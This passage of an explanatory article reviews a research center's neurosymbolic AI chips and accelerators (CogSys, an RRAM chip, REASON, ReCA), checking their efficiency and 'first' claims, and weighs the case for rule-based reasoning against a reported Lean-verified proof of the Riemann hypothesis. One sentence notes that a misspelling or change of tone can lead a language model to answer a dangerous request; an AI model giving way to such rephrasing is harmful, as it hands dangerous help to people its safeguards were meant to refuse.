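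| Chip | Process | Memory | Efficiency (TOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 40 nm | RRAM and SRAM | 10.8 |
| CHIMERA | 40 nm | RRAM | 2.2 |
| Georgia Tech tracking chip | 40 nm | RRAM and SRAM | 73.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 22 nm | MRAM | 12.1 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 22 nm | RRAM | 76.5 |

The new chip is well short of the record, even for its own laboratory and process. The numbers aren't fully comparable, because the chips differ in what they compute and how precisely. Liu and colleagues point out that Hsu's chip computes with analog signals inside the memory, which saves energy but makes it more sensitive to noise. Zhang's chip benefits from a newer process, a lower voltage and a network in which many weights are zero. The new chip does use the least energy per bit read of all the chips with RRAM or MRAM in the comparison, and it has the lowest operating voltage of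 those made in the same 40-nanometer RRAM process.

Anand Raghunathan, the center's co-director, told Georgia Tech in 2026 that the chip had shown "substantial improvements in efficiency over today's widely used hardware". Widely used hardware would normally mean GPUs and ordinary processors, but the published comparison is with specialized research chips. Liu and colleagues profiled neurosymbolic programs on an RTX 2080 Ti GPU but did not compare its energy per task with the chip's. Raghunathan is probably right, since the chip keeps its data close to its arithmetic units, but no figure for the improvement has been published.

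### Whether it is the first

Liu and colleagues call their chip the "first end-to-end silicon system" for general and efficient neurosymbolic inference, which means running already trained programs. Several older chips performed parts of this task. Purdue University's *Neuro-Symbolic Computing* dates some of the earliest hardware for vector-symbolic architectures to 2016–2018. Purdue University's *Compute-in-Memory (CIM) Chips* describes SAPIENS, a 40-nanometer RRAM chip from 2021 that learns from a single example. SAPIENS pairs a neural network with a memory that looks up stored items by their similarity to a new one.

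The closest precedent in the paper is Vega (2022), which has both a neural accelerator and a unit for vector-symbolic operations. Vega's vector unit watches for a signal and wakes the rest of the chip when it detects one. Liu and colleagues argue that because the vector unit always runs before the neural network, Vega is a poor fit for programs like NVSA, which run the network first.

The claim therefore holds up if it rests on the word "general", because none of these earlier chips ran such a range of neurosymbolic programs, some using vectors and others formal logic. "End-to-end" is harder to justify, since the scheduler runs on another computer and the tests were directed by a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist's control board.

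### Limits and the second generation

Memory is the chip's tightest limit. Even the compressed version of NVSA by Wan and colleagues, at 8 megabytes, is larger than the chip's RRAM and SRAM together. The chip must either run a smaller version or load the program in pieces, and loading pieces into RRAM is slow. The 40-nanometer process allows more memory than this. MINOTAUR, a 2024 chip for running and training the type of network behind language models, has 12 megabytes of RRAM in the same process. The Georgia Tech chip only runs trained programs, and because writing to RRAM is so slow, it would be a poor platform for an AI that keeps learning from the people around it, as Raychowdhury's original "digital human" was meant to do.

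The 40-nanometer process is also old. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (May 2026) reported that TetraMem, a Silicon Valley company, had made a 22-nanometer RRAM chip for AI and completed its first tests. Moving the Georgia Tech design to such a process should make it denser and more efficient without requiring any new ideas about neurosymbolic AI.

It is unknown whether the second generation will make that move. Georgia Tech gave no process, memory size or date when it reported the plan in March 2026, and no tape-out seems to have been reported by early December 2026. The first chip took about ten months from tape-out to an accepted paper. At that pace, the second would have to tape out by early 2027 for its results to appear before the center's five years end.

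## Systems for language models and robots, and the case for neurosymbolic AI

CogSys and the fabricated chip mostly pair symbolic reasoning with fairly small neural networks. Since 2024 the center's researchers have also worked on large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT.

In the 2024 overview *Neuro-Symbolic Architecture Meets Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Wan and colleagues pointed out that vector-symbolic programs need symbolic input, whereas a language model can extract meaning from ordinary text. They thought combining the two might keep track of context better and cut energy use by up to ten times.

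The later designs mostly replace the vectors with formal logic and probabilities. Slides from a February 2026 talk on *REASON* describe a robot that has to put away a bottle and a can. A language model translates the request into a formal planning language, and a rule-based planner searches for a physically possible sequence of moves. The robot is already holding the bottle, so it must put the bottle down to free its gripper, place the can, and then pick up the bottle again. The symbolic steps take more than 100 seconds per task on ordinary processors.

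### Where the time goes with a language model

In *Compositional AI Beyond LLMs* (2026), Wan and colleagues profile whole systems that combine language models with logical and probabilistic modules. *REASON*, by the same group, reports measurements of six programs, five with a language model and one with another kind of neural network. The last column below shows how much faster each program would run if its symbolic and probabilistic steps took no time.

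| Program | Task | Share of time on symbolic and probabilistic steps | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | proves geometry theorems | 63.8% | 2.8 times |
| R²-Guard | detects unsafe text | 62.7% | 2.7 times |
| GeLaTo | writes text under set constraints | 36.6% | 1.6 times |
| Ctrl-G | fills gaps in a text | 63.9% | 2.8 times |
| NeuroPC | classifies images | 50.5% | 2.0 times |
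| LINC | draws logical conclusions | 34.8% | 1.5 times |

These symbolic steps take about half the running time on average, compared with 87 percent for NVSA, the puzzle solver behind CogSys. The share depends on the language model. When GeLaTo and LINC used a smaller one, accuracy stayed about the same, but the symbolic share rose to 69.0 and 65.5 percent, respectively. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning would lower the share.

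Logic runs inefficiently on a GPU partly because of branching. A GPU runs its threads in groups that carry out the same instruction at the same time, so when some threads take a different branch, the others wait. In a typical logic routine, only 54 percent of the threads in a running group did useful work, compared with 96 percent in matrix multiplication. The arithmetic units were 29 percent busy, compared with 98 percent in matrix multiplication.

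### A small logic problem on REASON

REASON is an accelerator that sits beside a GPU and shares its memory. The GPU runs the language model, and REASON does the logical and probabilistic reasoning. While REASON works on one problem, the GPU can start on the next.

Suppose a meeting has three rules:

1. Ann or Ben comes.
2. If Ann stays away, so does Cara.
3. If Ben comes, so does Cara.

Checking whether all three rules can hold at once is a Boolean satisfiability problem, in which a program looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy every rule. REASON's software first rewrites each rule as a choice between alternatives. The second rule becomes "Ann comes or Cara stays away", and the third becomes "Ben stays away or Cara comes". The software then builds a graph in which each rule's alternatives feed into an "or" node, and all the "or" nodes feed into a single "and" node.

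Next, the software prunes the graph. If Ben comes, Cara comes, and by the second rule Cara comes only if Ann does. So if Ben comes, Ann comes too, and "Ann or Ben" can be shortened to "Ann". The paper states this pruning rule backwards. As written, it would keep Ben and drop Ann, forcing Ben to come even though the rules let him stay away. The error is probably only in the text, since pruning hardly changed the programs' accuracy.

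Pruning all but solves a problem this small. Larger ones need a search, which the same rules can illustrate if the software skips the pruning. The hardware is a tree of simple units, with a controller at the root and the rules at the leaves:

1. The controller guesses that Ann stays away and sends this down the tree.
2. Two leaves react at once. The first rule now requires Ben to come, and the second requires Cara to stay away.
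3. Both results travel up to the controller. It sends "Ben comes" back down and puts "Cara stays away" in a queue.
4. The third rule now requires Cara to come, which contradicts the result in the queue.
5. The controller empties the queue, cancels any memory fetch still under way and drops the guess. Ann must come.

With Ann there, Ben and Cara can both stay away, and all three rules hold. In the paper's example, which has more variables, a guess takes four clock cycles to reach the leaves, and the contradiction returns to the controller on the 23rd cycle.

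Real problems can have far more rules than fit on the chip, so REASON keeps an index of which rules a new fact might affect, fetches only those, and works through the queue while it waits for memory. The tree also shortens the path a message travels. A message to 1,024 leaves passes through about 10 levels, compared with about 32 steps on a grid of the same size, where distance grows with the square root of the grid's size.

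### Probabilities on the same tree

For probabilistic programs, the units add and multiply instead of checking rules. A node might combine two explanations of what a camera sees, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If each explanation gives the image a probability of 0.2, the first contributes 0.18 and the second 0.02, so 90 percent of the total "flows" through the first branch. In general, for a branch c that feeds into a node n,

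flow through c = (weight of c × probability from c ÷ total probability at n) × flow into n

The software adds up each branch's flow over a set of example inputs and removes the branches with the least flow. Both kinds of pruning together reduce the six programs' memory use by 31.7 percent on average. AlphaGeometry still solves 83 percent of a set of olympiad problems, and no program's accuracy or success rate drops by more than one percentage point in the tests.

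### How much faster REASON is

REASON's designers laid it out in detail for the same 28-nanometer process as CogSys but did not fabricate it. They simulated it beside the GPU of a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia board. The design covers 6 mm² and uses 2.12 watts. They report 0.8 seconds per task, which is 50 times faster than the Orin board and 12 times faster than an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, but only 1.6 times faster than an A100 data-center GPU.

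*REASON* presents these as end-to-end results, which is hard to square with its own profile. The language model stays on the GPU, so on the A6000 no program could gain more than the 2.8 times in the table. Memory speed points the same way. To write each word or part of a word, a language model normally has to read all its weights. The smaller model in the profile has 7 billion, or 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the simulated memory delivers 104 gigabytes a second:

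14 ÷ 104 ≈ 0.13 seconds

In 0.8 seconds, that model could generate about six word parts. The reported speedups therefore probably cover only the logic and probability steps. If those steps ran 12 times faster and the language model's speed stayed the same, AlphaGeometry as a whole would be about 2.4 times faster and LINC about 1.5 times faster.

The energy figure, 681 times better than the A6000, also calls for caution because the 2.12 watts exclude the GPU that runs the language model. Any speedup comes mostly from the hardware, since the new software alone reduced running time on the Orin board by only 13 to 22 percent.

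### ReCA and teams of robots

*ReCA* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of robots or simulated characters that share jobs such as cooking and moving objects. Each system uses a language model to plan and to write messages, and a conventional search program to work out how to move.

Planning and messages take most of the time, because the agents call the language model again and again. Adding agents makes matters worse in one of two ways. If each agent plans for itself, delays grow steeply, and if one planner directs everybody, more tasks fail. Wan and colleagues made four main changes:

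- Agents run a language model locally, plan before they write messages, and take several actions per plan. Four or five actions worked best.
- A short-term memory holds recent actions and conversations, and a long-term memory holds facts about the surroundings and the task. One very large memory had caused inconsistencies and slow lookups.
- Agents form clusters, with central planning inside each cluster and negotiation between clusters. Five agents per cluster worked best.
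- A separate circuit finds routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly extends the route for which the distance covered plus the estimated distance left is smallest. One part of the circuit calculates these costs, and another keeps the candidates in order.

The team tested three existing agent systems on six simulated tasks, running the language models on an A6000 GPU and the route finding on an FPGA. Success rates rose by 4 percent on average, and tasks finished about eight times faster (8.2 times on one slide and 8.4 on the next). Three of the four changes are mostly software, so anyone with an ordinary GPU may be able to get much of the gain.

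ReCA also differs from REASON in the role it gives the language model. Both use psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. In REASON, the language model is the fast part and logic is the slow part, whereas in ReCA the language model does the deliberate reasoning and a rule-based search handles routine movement. The center's researchers were therefore already relying on a language model for high-level plans in 2025.

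### The case for the bet

Raychowdhury and Raghunathan defended the center's work on neurosymbolic AI after its 2026 review. Raychowdhury told Georgia Tech that neurosymbolic algorithms, not models like ChatGPT, had solved many of the interesting problems that industry and universities were working on. The university's article adds that language models "struggle with reasoning", and that explicit rules can make deductions predictable, verifiable and understandable to people. Raghunathan argued on safety grounds that new algorithms have to be more reliable, transparent and explainable, because AI's mistakes in the physical world have real consequences.

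The case for neurosymbolic AI combines two independent claims: that language models reason poorly, and that rules make AI easier to check and therefore to trust.

The CogSys paper cites NVSA's accuracy on Raven's matrices as evidence of ability. NVSA scored 98.8 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for people, 89.0 percent for GPT-4 and 53.4 percent for ResNet, an image-recognition network. GPT-4 scored higher than people, but it dates from March 2023 and is several generations old, so its score is no guide to what language models can do now. NVSA also has a large advantage, because its designers built in the attributes that matter and the kinds of rule to look for. Its score shows that explicit rules work very well when someone already knows what form the rules take.

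AlphaGeometry better supports the center's case for neurosymbolic AI. Its language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a rule-based engine deduces what follows. According to the CogSys paper, it solves geometry problems at the level of olympiad gold medalists, while GPT-4 failed completely.

Researchers outside the center have made similar arguments. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) say that making models larger is not enough, and point to persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a more mixed picture. Language models handle many kinds of tasks, produce new sentence structures and are increasingly fluent in programming languages, which are symbolic systems. But a misspelling or a change of tone can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request. People share some weaknesses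 with language models, such as letting what they know about the world distort their judgment of whether an argument is logically valid.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*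 (November 2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Language models now appear able to reason at the highest level. Saying that they "struggle with reasoning" was already doubtful in March 2026 and is now wrong as a general statement. They can also make discoveries without a proof checker's rules. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes another major proof, of the local smoothing conjecture in analysis, that its models found on October 18 and put into the proof checker Lean only the next day.

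Neurosymbolic researchers can answer that a rule-based program certified the result. They have long favored systems in which a neural network proposes answers and a set of rules verifies them. Nobody can read 17 million lines closely, so without the checker mathematicians would have had to trust much of the proof without checking it.

Both readings are right. The proof is strong evidence against the center's claim about ability and good evidence for its claim about trust. It also favors a more modest role for rules than they have in most of the center's designs. The rules produce the deductions in NVSA and AlphaGeometry, but in the Riemann proof a language model did much of that work, and the rules determined whether it was accepted.

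One proof also doesn't show how often a model goes wrong. A mathematician can use a checker to discard a thousand failed attempts and publish the one that passes. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has only one attempt, so Raghunathan's point about physical mistakes still holds.

Rules can't remove every mistake, though. A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the statements it receives, but in systems like LINC or the robot planner, a neural network writes those statements. If the network mistranslates a sentence, the answer can be wrong even when the logic is correct.

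### Whether checking needs special hardware

Mathematics apparently doesn't need specialized hardware. Lean runs on ordinary processors, and the community certified even this enormous proof within about a day. None of the center's chips would have helped much. CogSys speeds up vector arithmetic, and REASON's compiler removes phrases such as "for every" before the hardware starts work, but a theorem about infinitely many numbers needs those phrases.

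Special hardware is easier to justify for search than for checking. A program can check a proposed guest list for the meeting by reading each rule once, but to find a list it may have to try many combinations. Three people allow only 8 combinations, while 100 people allow about 10³⁰. Good solvers avoid nearly all of these, so they can handle large industrial problems, but the time needed for the hardest cases still grows very quickly as variables are added. If each extra variable doubles the work, a chip that is 12 times faster can handle only three or four more variables in the same time.

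The need for such a chip therefore depends on how soon an answer is needed and how much power is available. A mathematician can wait overnight for an answer, but a robot that pauses for 100 seconds between plans is of little use, and it may not be able to carry a 300-watt GPU. REASON would suit robots best, provided they keep using formal planners rather than leaving planning to language models.

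### What the papers measure

The papers on the center's main designs all promote neurosymbolic AI as more transparent or trustworthy, but they test neither quality. The researchers measured accuracy, speed, energy and chip area for CogSys; power, memory errors and accuracy for the fabricated chip; and success rates, number of steps and running time for ReCA. In their 2025 tutorial, Wan and colleagues summarize their results as improvements in efficiency and scalability.

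*REASON* comes closest to testing trustworthiness, because R²-Guard's task is to detect unsafe text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, R²-Guard scored 0.758 before the software changes and 0.752 after them on one test, and 0.878 before and 0.881 after on another, so pruning did little harm. The scores can't be used to judge whether R²-Guard is safer than a language model doing the same job, which the experiment was not meant to test.

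Pruning could even reduce trustworthiness without a noticeable change in such averages. The software removes the branches that contribute least across its example data, and the designers guarantee a limit only on the average loss. A branch that matters in one case out of 100,000 contributes almost nothing to an average, but in a safety filter or a robot it may prevent an accident.

Explainability can be measured, though less easily than speed. Researchers could give one group of people the chain of rules behind each of a system's answers, give another group a language model's written explanation, and count how many wrong answers each group catches.
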